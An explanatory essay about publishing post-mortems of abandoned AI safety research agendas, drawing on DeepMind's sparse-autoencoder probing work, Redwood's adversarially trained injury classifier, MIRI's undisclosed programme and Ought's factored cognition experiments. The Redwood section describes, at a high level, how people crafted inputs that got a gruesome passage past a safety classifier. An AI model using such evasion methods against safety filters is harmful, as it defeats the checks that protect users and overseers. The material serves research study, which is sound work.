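# Publishing post-mortems of abandoned AI safety research agendas

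## What is a research post-mortem, and why does the reason for stopping matter?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work is organised into research agendas, which are connected programmes of work based on a shared hypothesis about what will help make AI safe. These agendas often fail. When a team drops one or cuts it back, it can publish a post-mortem, which is a public account, by people who did the work, of what they tried, what happened and why they made that decision. If the team moves on without publishing one, outsiders have to guess what happened and why.

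Four organisations have stopped or cut back a line of research in quite different ways. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in 2025 why their team was moving most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active components that people may be able to interpret. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) describes the nonprofit's attempt to build a filter that never let through text describing an injury. The project used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a model and then train the model on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known mostly for theory, began a largely undisclosed programme in 2017, and MIRI (2020) announced that the programme had largely failed. Ought, another nonprofit, studied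 factored cognition, which means splitting a hard task into small pieces so that each person works on one and sees little of the whole. Most of its staff later moved to a new organisation around Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### Agendas, post-mortems and their neighbours

Research agendas have no clear boundaries. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, a topic page on a forum where many people in the field write, treats them as statements of what a group is working on, or thinks others should work on. *Methodology*, the notes behind a 2025 survey of the field, uses the term more loosely for research activity that spans several papers and organisations and may be united by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It places Anthropic's work on circuits inside neural networks at the very coherent end of the range, and "iterative alignment", the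 common practice of nudging models by optimising their outputs, which has no leader, at the other. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), calls an agenda "an odd unit".

A team can quit an agenda that other teams still pursue, so its post-mortem may cover little beyond its own attempt. If an agenda has no leader, nobody is in a good position to write a post-mortem.

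LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* defines a post-mortem as a reflection on what went well, what didn't and the cause of any failures. It distinguishes this from a post about changed beliefs, because a retrospective covers actions and outcomes and evaluates the choices and thinking behind them. EA Forum's *Postmortems and retrospectives* adds optional contents such as lessons, data, and whether and how anyone should run a similar project again. For an abandoned agenda, that last item is arguably the most important.

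People easily confuse post-mortems with other documents, such as negative-result papers. A negative-result paper reports that a method did not work as hoped, but it doesn't report a decision, and the finding may not lead anyone to stop. Smith and colleagues considered their own negative result "disheartening but not enough to pivot", and changed course only because other groups had published separate negative results on related uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

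A strategy update, by contrast, announces a decision, often with little of the evidence behind it. MIRI's 2020 announcement appeared in a general update, alongside budget figures and a possible move away from Berkeley. Readers learn that the leadership had lost hope, but not much about what anyone had tried.

The word "post-mortem" also carries some misleading associations from engineering incident reports. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, describes how engineers rebuild the timeline of an outage from logs and chat messages, measure the impact and write a list of action items. Most teams keep the exercise "blameless", which means they examine the systems and processes that allowed the failure instead of looking for a culprit. Much of this carries over badly to research. Engineers investigating an outage know the system can work and need to find out what broke, whereas nobody knows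 whether an abandoned research agenda could ever have worked. A research team also has no need to single out a colleague, but if the team did the work poorly, that is close to the most useful fact it can give outsiders.

### How an agenda ends

A team may stop outright, or it may deprioritise the work (the word Smith and colleagues chose), moving most of its effort elsewhere without declaring the direction worthless or closed. It may also turn the work into a product, which keeps the people and the software but may drop the original research question. In other cases, people gradually leave the work and nobody announces anything.

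A research agenda can have disappointing results and still be active. *Have we already lost*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, lists several ambitious agendas that had not succeeded "in a massive way", including singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, and the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalise explanations of what networks do. Work on these agendas continues, so even if their teams published many negative results, a post-mortem would not be due yet.

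Agendas that end silently are the hardest to study. The best evidence comes from volunteers who try to list every active agenda. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". Its entry for Ought records that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened", but the details are unclear. Later editions have a section called the Graveyard for agendas known to be inactive, and a separate list for work that is continuing but produced nothing public that year. The 2024 Graveyard includes MIRI's agent foundations work, a theoretical programme on the nature of rational agents, with only a note that some of the people continue to work on alignment elsewhere. The Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists half of FAIR (Meta's AI research lab) and an effort to build a science of AI evaluations,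 without giving a reason for either.

*Methodology* explains that, for most of the quiet or inactive agendas, the 2025 edition's compilers checked with people involved whether they had missed any output. They also used only public information. A survey of that kind can establish that work has stopped, but the people who stopped have to explain why.

Outsiders may not even know that work on an agenda has stopped. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Jessica Taylor (2017) described leaving a MIRI agenda called Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems (a public agenda, separate from the undisclosed programme). Taylor was officially its lead but worked on other things for much of the period, and admitted that this made the official story "somewhat misleading". Anyone counting agendas by their official leads would have counted this one as active.

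### What a useful account contains

A reader who is deciding whether to pick up an abandoned idea needs to know:

- what the original bet was, and what success would have looked like
- what the team tried, and what that cost
- what the results were
- what the team thinks caused the failure
- what would change the team's mind
- what other people can reuse

Taylor's post is a short personal statement rather than an official one, but it covers most of this list. It also shows where such accounts tend to lack detail.

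The bet was that eight theoretical problems, all about aligning systems not too different from current machine learning, were important and plausibly solvable. Taylor acknowledged that it was less clear what success would have looked like. One problem was how to give a system goals about the outside world, rather than a reward signal to maximise, as existing methods do. Taylor was not sure that this problem had a recognisable mathematical statement. When success is this unclear, there is no real test for an agenda to fail, and a newcomer would want to know that before spending a year on it.

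The post gives specifics about only one thing the researchers tried, a line of work on getting a learning system to notice when its training examples leave a question open. Taylor judged it a dead end, though without high confidence. Work on the other problems had produced a slightly better but still vague way of thinking about them, and no concrete progress towards solutions. The post doesn't estimate how many months of work the agenda received, so readers have to infer this from dates. Taylor began thinking about the priorities behind the agenda around March 2016 and published the post in June 2017, with several other projects in between. The missing estimate matters because one person working in spare weeks would probably fail to solve a hard problem even with a good idea, so failure would be stronger evidence against the idea if a full team had spent three years on it.

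The diagnosis is the strongest part. Taylor thought the main cause was that the problems were very difficult, and compared them with those in MIRI's agent foundations agenda, which had seen more progress. Taylor attributed that progress to the agenda's problems having come from a strong intuition that a solution ought to exist. The argument for the abandoned agenda had been weaker: the existing approach has a flaw, humans seem to do something different, so something better must be possible. Taylor also mentioned a personal preference for theory over experiment, which suited these problems badly. The comparison isn't controlled, since agent foundations had more than a year's head start, but it gives readers a specific explanation to dispute, unlike a bare "it was too hard".

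Taylor says little about what would justify returning to the agenda. The post lists several beliefs that had shifted against it, but no condition that would shift them back. Smith and colleagues did give loose conditions for returning to SAEs, either a particularly important and tractable direction or significant progress on the method's core issues.

Taylor still recommended the original paper to newcomers as a list of problems and an example of a style of thinking. Taylor also concluded that, when choosing problems, it is better to follow a strong intuition that a problem is solvable than an argument that it might be. A strong intuition can be wrong, but it rests on a model that research can test.

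### Why the cause matters

When MIRI announced that its 2017 programme had failed, its executive director, Nate Soares, named three possible causes but did not know which was right: MIRI's implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Other projects can also fail because of poor execution, a problem too hard for the time available, or a wrong idea.

How other researchers should respond depends on why the work stopped. If it was poorly executed, a better team could reasonably try again right away. If the problem was too hard for the time available, the idea may still be sound, but another group with the same number of years probably won't finish either. (Soares gave time a lot of weight because he thought the field was working under a deadline.) If the idea was wrong, nobody should repeat it, and other ideas that rest on the same assumption become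 more doubtful.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an outsider gives an idea a 30% chance of being workable, and unworkable ideas always fail. Of 100 such ideas, each pursued by a similar team, 30 are workable and 70 are not.

Now the outsider learns only that the project failed. Research is hard, so the outsider assumes that this team would have failed 80% of the time even with a workable idea. On that assumption, 24 of the 30 workable ideas fail, along with all 70 unworkable ones. Since 24 of the 94 failures had a workable idea, the outsider's estimate that this idea was workable falls only slightly, from 30% to about 26%.

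Suppose instead that the team publishes a full account showing that it did the work well enough that a workable idea would have failed only 20% of the time. Then 6 of the 30 workable ideas fail along with all 70 unworkable ones, and the chance that the idea was workable falls to 6 out of 76, or about 8%. If the account instead shows that the project would have collapsed whatever the idea's merit, perhaps because the funding vanished before anyone ran the main experiment, then all 100 projects fail, 30 of them with workable ideas, and the outsider's estimate stays at 30%.

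| What the outsider learns (invented numbers) | Workable ideas that fail, out of 30 | Unworkable ideas that fail, out of 70 | Chance that the idea is workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the project failed | 24 | 70 | about 26% |
| The team would rarely have failed with a workable idea | 6 | 70 | about 8% |
| The project would have collapsed regardless | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If *p* is the starting probability that the idea is workable and *f* is the chance that this team would have failed with a workable idea, the new probability is *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*). The smaller *f* is, the more the failure should lower the outsider's estimate. A failure is therefore strong evidence against an idea if the team worked carefully, but very little evidence if the work was done badly. Redwood Research placed its own project closer to the second case, writing that its results gave little evidence about whether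 better execution might succeed in more tractable settings.

The 26% also doesn't show why the first team failed, which matters to anyone thinking of trying again. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the 80% failure rate came from poor execution, and a second team could reduce it to 20% by executing better. That team's chance of success would be 26% times 80%, or about 20%. If the 80% came from the difficulty of the problem, a second team with the same time would face the same failure rate, and its chance of success would be 26% times 20%, or about 5%. The two outsiders have the same opinion of the idea, but a second attempt is four times as likely to succeed if the first failed because of poor execution.

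The calculation is crude, because few ideas are simply workable or unworkable; a method can disappoint in general and still be useful for a narrow job. A bigger problem is that *f* usually comes from the team's judgement of itself, and a team that still likes its idea has a motive to blame the execution. At MIRI, many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory after the programme had failed. They may well have been right, but an outsider can only check a judgement like that against a description of what the team did and how long it spent. A diagnosis is therefore much less useful without a record of the work.

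## What can other researchers learn from a team's own account?

Smith and colleagues published a detailed record of their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and their reasons for cutting it back. The record allowed other researchers to dispute how the team interpreted its own experiment.

### What the DeepMind team tested

A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A single number in the list rarely stands for anything recognisable. An SAE rewrites each list *x* as a weighted sum of directions:

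*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *m* is often in the tens of thousands, but for any given text nearly all the weights *z* are zero. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and having many non-zero weights. Researchers call the components latents and hope each one will match a concept people can name, such as legal terminology.

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents, which doesn't show whether the latents mean anything. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that simpler methods didn't.

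The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. The team mainly compared SAE probes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar data but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that can use every number may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. In an early version of the experiment, for example, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could do well by looking for question marks. The team hoped that a sparse SAE probe, which can use only a few latents, would rely on the concepts that mattered.

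The researchers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They scored each probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

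Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat, so it fine-tuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

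The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but out of distribution they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones. The SAEs were therefore apparently discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison is harder on SAEs than it looks, for two reasons. The linear probes scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best have tied. The linear probes also benefited from the SAEs, because the team found the question-mark problem by inspecting SAE latents and then cleaned the data for both methods. Smith and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and nobody could have worked it out from the scores.

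### From the result to the decision

The scores don't show why the SAE probes lost. Smith and colleagues offered four explanations, which have different implications for anyone still working on SAEs.

| Possible explanation | What it would mean for SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would struggle, which may be a fundamental problem (or the labels may just be fuzzy) |
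| The SAEs learn the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training might help |
| The SAEs lack some of the relevant concepts | Better training might help |
| The SAEs represent misleading patterns as well as they represent the real signal | Removing misleading latents might help, though cleaning the data had already done much the same |

The team guessed that several of these were true at once. It also admitted that, in hindsight, it was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

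This alone would be a weak reason to redirect a research team. Parallel results were decisive, including other groups' failures to use SAEs to steer a model's behaviour or make it unlearn something. One failure might only mean that someone picked an unsuitable task. But the team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat simple methods.

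The closest parallel work was on probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. Across 113 datasets, they found no consistent gain from adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods. Some early successes also shrank once the researchers improved the ordinary methods. For instance, SAE probes that used every token in a text won 19.6% of comparisons at first, but 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also use every token.

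*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also noted how few negative results there were about SAEs on practical tasks. The paper preceded DeepMind's decision and contributed to it. It wasn't fully independent evidence, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the DeepMind post, and both projects relied heavily on the same family of SAEs.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its experiment. Marks argued that even if SAEs split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the result is evidence against interpretability in general, at least for this kind of task. Marks preferred a test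 in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use.

Nanda, who leads the team, replied that the probing result was only one of his reasons. He also cited failures on other tasks, technical defects such as missing features, and the few successes, which seemed contrived or were all about discovery. He said it was awkward to convey an overall change of mind alongside an experiment that was just one factor in it. He still counted the gap against SAEs because it implied that they had failed to find the right concepts, but said his team disagreed about how much weight to give it. Arthur Conmy, another author of the post, had moved towards Marks's view and become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole.

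Marks seems to be right about the experiment, and the team's own doubts about an ideal SAE support his objection. The objection also applies to much of what Kantamneni and colleagues did, but not in the same way to the failures at steering and unlearning. The decision is therefore still defensible, though the evidence for it is weaker than a count of negative results would suggest. Outsiders can make this adjustment only when a team lists its reasons separately.

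The moderator who curated the post on LessWrong liked that it reported both negative results and the "deeper shift" they had caused, and thought it "pretty well-calibrated" about how large that shift should be. The team had been careful about this, calling SAEs unlikely to be a game-changer but keeping them as a tool for debugging datasets and exploring strange behaviour.

The team also used the post to release unfinished work, a method for training SAEs so that fewer latents fire on a large share of all text. Such latents are often hard to interpret. When a reader questioned whether the method was principled, a member of the team answered that they would probably have checked it further if they were continuing with SAEs, but had thought it better to release it than not.

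### What happened to SAE research afterwards

Scepticism about SAEs predated DeepMind's post. *EIS XIII* (2024), a commentary on Anthropic's work, had already objected that illustrative examples did not show SAEs to be competitive tools for diagnosing and debugging models, so it is hard to say how much of the field's later caution came from DeepMind.

In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and toward problems where the team could measure progress on current models. SAEs were one of the paper's case studies, but the team also cited more capable models and disappointing progress across ambitious interpretability work as reasons for the change.

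The December post added what the first had mostly left out, that the team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it had made "significant tactical errors", chiefly by trying to improve reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score would mean. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, was blunter about the first half of 2024, saying "I honestly don't think I learned that much". These admissions are probably more useful than the AUROC figures to a team about to begin a similar project.

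The team also reported evidence against its own position. Another group had found SAEs better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although SAEs did worse on English-only data. In the comments, one critic objected to the wider strategy, arguing that researchers who choose projects for their foreseeable impact will miss important discoveries. The critic pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Someone who agrees could accept every SAE result and still think the team had given up on ambitious work too early.

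By 2026 other researchers were questioning the measurements themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cited DeepMind's findings among the negative results that raised doubts about whether SAEs recover meaningful features. They trained SAEs whose directions had to stay fixed at, or close to, random starting values. If the usual scores reflect real learning, normal SAEs should beat these easily, but the differences were small:

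| Measure | Normal SAEs | Randomly constrained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact while leaving others alone) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions constrained only to stay near their starting values can still change a good deal. When the researchers fixed them completely, the causal-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

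Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic version, three of the four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This fits DeepMind's suggestion that its SAEs lacked some relevant concepts, though artificial data can't show that this caused the problem with harmful intent. The researchers described their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method.

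SAEs also have defenders. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, whereas SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda made nearly the same distinction in his talk. The case for discovery is also open to challenge, however, because Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws in datasets with simple methods too, although SAEs made the job easier. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs, was announced in late December 2025.

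### How Redwood corrected its own account

Redwood's injury filter screened fiction written by a language model. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and a classifier was supposed to reject every continuation that introduced an injury. Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes, to practise making an AI system avoid something serious that is hard to define precisely.

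The first post about the results presented them as progress. After adversarial training, people using Redwood's search tools needed 26 minutes to find an input that fooled the classifier, up from 13. The estimated failure rate on ordinary inputs went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference well within the uncertainty. One commenter, who had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, asked whether the project had worked. A team member called this an excellent question and wished the post had said more about it.

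The takeaways post, published later in 2022, was much more direct. The classifier still failed on randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had neither reduced how often this happened nor eliminated the worst failures. One team member used the tools to construct, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character dies gruesomely, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Redwood also added a note at the top of the first post calling its tone "overly positive", which was valuable because people who find that post through a link or a search may otherwise never see the correction.

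Readers' questions also improved Redwood's measurements. In the first post, Redwood reported that its tools were about a thousand times more efficient than random sampling at finding failures. A commenter pointed out that people deliberately looking for failures would do far better than random sampling even without tools. Redwood then compared contractors working with and without the tools, and found that the tools made them about twice as fast, at least at finding mild failures.

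The team's explanations were specific enough for someone else to act on. Contractors had mostly found borderline cases because their instructions favoured driving the classifier's score as low as possible over finding the most blatant injuries. The team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tools, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger Redwood cared about. A small model could miss an injury because it hadn't understood the text, and using a larger model might fix that without revealing much about alignment. Redwood labelled all this "informed speculation" because it had not tested the proposed changes.

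At the time of the takeaways post, the team was still excited about adversarial training and planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. In comments under an anonymous 2023 critique of Redwood, Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised on the work, gave part of the explanation for why it stopped.

The critics had called the original failure "wholly unsurprising" given almost a decade of similar attempts by other researchers. Steinhardt replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight, and blamed the execution, not the choice of problem. He wrote that Redwood then tried several simpler settings and stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted. He thought it should have reached that decision point within one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing the existing research well enough, and the team once spent a few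 weeks stuck on what was essentially a known problem. He also thought the original project had pursued two ambitious goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a human definition of failure, when Redwood mainly cared about the attacks.

The critics revised their text to separate the choice of problem from its execution. Steinhardt's diagnosis is encouraging for anyone considering a second attempt, since a team that knows the literature could avoid some of the same mistakes. But his comments contain no results from the simpler settings, so outsiders can't tell whether better execution would have been enough. Someone who read only Redwood's own two posts would not have known that the follow-up work had ended.

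The same critics understood that Redwood was also moving away from interpretability, by then its other main line of research, but they reported no finding that had prompted the change. Redwood later became better known for AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

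## What is lost when the explanation is partial or missing?

Redwood's posts at least let outsiders judge its main project. MIRI and Ought gave them less information. MIRI published almost nothing about the work in its 2017 programme. Ought published detailed results from its factored cognition experiments, but no report on why it stopped them.

### MIRI's undisclosed programme

The main public description of the programme is an update by Nate Soares (2018) explaining MIRI's new research directions. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. It can produce a capable system without anyone understanding what the system has learned. Soares thought an advanced AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, so MIRI was looking for new foundations that would be as widely applicable as gradient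 descent but transparent from the start.

The programme's two other strands were an attempt to work out parts of cognition in a way that people could follow, and experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had tried in software before. The team built programs to test its intuitions and wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Outsiders learned little more than this about the content of the research. Soares wrote that MIRI would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon". He also admitted that the evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations, so even someone with full access might have struggled to tell how well the research was going.

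The secrecy came from MIRI's new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons, the first being the risk of helping people build more powerful AI. His example of a discovery that would be safe to publish was interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower bound through every calculation and so makes computing more trustworthy but no faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which can't classify pictures by itself but helped people invent the methods that do. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

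Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Finally, explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Soares likened MIRI's current work to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

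The comparison with Faraday works only if someone later formalizes the research, as Maxwell did with Faraday's. Soares listed five drawbacks of MIRI's secrecy policy: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, help outside researchers, get feedback and raise money, and keeping secrets would add overhead. He wasn't very worried about the drawback for outside researchers. None of the five concerned what would happen if the research failed, in which case outsiders would get neither a formal theory nor the notes.

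By December 2019 MIRI saw "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it announced that the programme had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He gave three possible causes and was unsure which was to blame, but one reason for stopping was that the work was moving too slowly for the deadline he thought the field faced. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the work, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

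MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic. The 2017 programme had been its largest focus for several years, but MIRI also ran others and did not say how much each cost. The programme probably cost several million dollars in total, but without that breakdown it is hard to be more precise.

Donors and job applicants learned from the 2020 update what the leaders now thought of the programme. The update was much less useful to another researcher who wanted a transparent alternative to gradient descent. That researcher would know that a well-funded group had tried something similar, but not which of the three strands had gone furthest, what the software was supposed to do or where it fell short. Outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the mathematics failed or the ideas never became precise enough to test. When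 MIRI (2025) appealed for donations, a commenter was still asking roughly what the less sensitive undisclosed projects had been.

### Does MIRI's failure show that alignment is hard?

MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One reason was that the field had made little technical progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI".

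The failure of MIRI's 2017 programme is weak evidence that alignment is extremely hard, though a reader could easily conclude from MIRI's years of unsuccessful work that it must be. MIRI was trying to do without gradient descent, so the failure mostly suggests that a replacement is hard to find. It is little evidence about whether people can align systems trained in the ordinary way. MIRI had other arguments for pessimism about those systems, but readers can assess them without knowing anything about the programme.

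A commenter on the 2024 update objected more broadly, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. A field with the wrong concepts can look stuck until someone finds better ones, and then it may move quickly.

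The shared assumptions probably matter more than the small number of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that alignment is solvable in the time available, and that each attempt would fail 80% of the time even if it is. Ten independent failures would reduce the 30% to about 4%. But if all ten rested on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, they would count as one failure, and the estimate would fall only to about 26%.

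MIRI's programme is hard to place between these extremes. Soares had described the new work as closely connected to MIRI's older agent foundations research, so outsiders shouldn't treat the two as fully independent attempts. But they can't tell how much the two had in common, because MIRI kept the relevant details private.

The objection has limits too, because its examples from physics are all problems that somebody eventually solved, and MIRI was arguing that time would run out, not that alignment was impossible. MIRI also changed its strategy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. So someone could agree with the new strategy and still think the failed programme proved very little.

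Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the strategy. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that could support regulation, such as research on safety standards. The footnote was useful because readers could compare her reasons with the official ones. They can't make that comparison for the 2017 programme. They know that some staff wanted to rescue it, but not what those staff thought had gone wrong or how they hoped to fix it.

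Some readers summed up the story as MIRI giving up on alignment. One commenter thought this had demoralised young people who might otherwise have worked on the problem. But MIRI had written in the update that "it would be a mistake to give up", and it was continuing some research. A staff member also rejected the phrase in a separate discussion, explaining that Soares and Yudkowsky did not currently see a technical agenda promising enough to focus on personally or to make the organisation's overriding priority. The staff member thought that not knowing what to do was different from knowing and refusing to do it.

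"Gave up" is wrong as a description of MIRI as a whole, but it is closer to the truth about the two leaders and their own main project. If readers had seen the technical work, they could have argued about whether the leaders were right to drop it, which would have been more useful than arguing about a phrase.

### What Ought's experiments found

Factored cognition matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. If a hard judgement can be split into small ones that people can check, they might be able to trust an answer that none of them could check alone. When Ought tested this idea, AI models were not good enough at open-ended reasoning, so it mostly used human participants.

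Ought (2018) described seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people in each. It called its experiments so far exploratory, meaning they were not intended to provide substantial evidence for or against the idea. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to answer a question about a music review but could read only 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, had read the whole review and each proposed an answer. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, each of which started a new round in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review, so the judges could rely on those.

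Ought had not yet shown that splitting up the evaluation of answers worked reliably. Many of the strategies that participants invented suited only this game. The number of rounds also grew, and one game ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought had a similar problem with its earlier approach, which asked people to split up the task itself. It used that approach until March 2019 and dropped it partly because it needed enormous numbers of pieces.

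The last report on the human experiments, Ought (2020), covered a simpler test. Experts read a film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built a short argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

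Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, which averaged about four steps, Ought found a way of combining the judgments that accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. This was reasonably encouraging because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims.

The result also depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, because judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though no argument had more than about five steps. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and with two other settings accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought also couldn't show that longer arguments worked better than shorter ones, which is a serious gap because factored cognition is supposed to handle hard problems by adding more steps.

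Some of the mistakes suggest that the idea might be difficult in principle, because a judge who sees only a small part of a text will sometimes miss what is obvious from the whole. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, sounded convincing because the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review and nobody could fit it into a short rebuttal. Ought thought that larger arguments and rebuttals in people's own words might help, but it hadn't tested either.

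The report openly described other flaws. Ought's employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, had written the claims and the arguments for them. Some participants had judged several steps of the same argument, which could have given them extra context. Ought wanted to fix more of the design in advance in future experiments, and hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

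### From experiments to Elicit

Ought published no further report on the human experiments. It later mentioned that it had wrapped them up at the end of 2019, shortly before it published the report with its list of improvements for next time. It may not yet have decided against running more. Outsiders had reason to expect more, since Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, which records a grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020, describes Ought as an organisation that "conducts research on factored cognition".

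Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) presented Elicit as a tool for making predictions where data are scarce. Ought still called factored cognition "yet unproven", and saw forecasting as a way to test methods of delegating thinking to machines. By 2022 Elicit had become a research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers. Ought (September 2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit. The board's reasons were that Elicit could raise money and grow, and that Ought's stake was valuable. The announcement did not discuss whether factored cognition had worked. Elicit reported $9 million in seed funding and described its mission as the same as Ought's, to scale up good reasoning with machine learning.

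In about 2023 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, asked about the missing experiments in a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), a forum post that linked to the January 2020 report. Dai found the results inconclusive and couldn't find anything more recent. He asked whether anyone knew "the story of what happened" and what it implied about whether factored cognition was viable. In September 2025 his was still the only comment. Ought's *Updates*, the organisation's list of its own posts, would not have helped him, since it goes from the January report to a fundraising announcement and then to forecasting.

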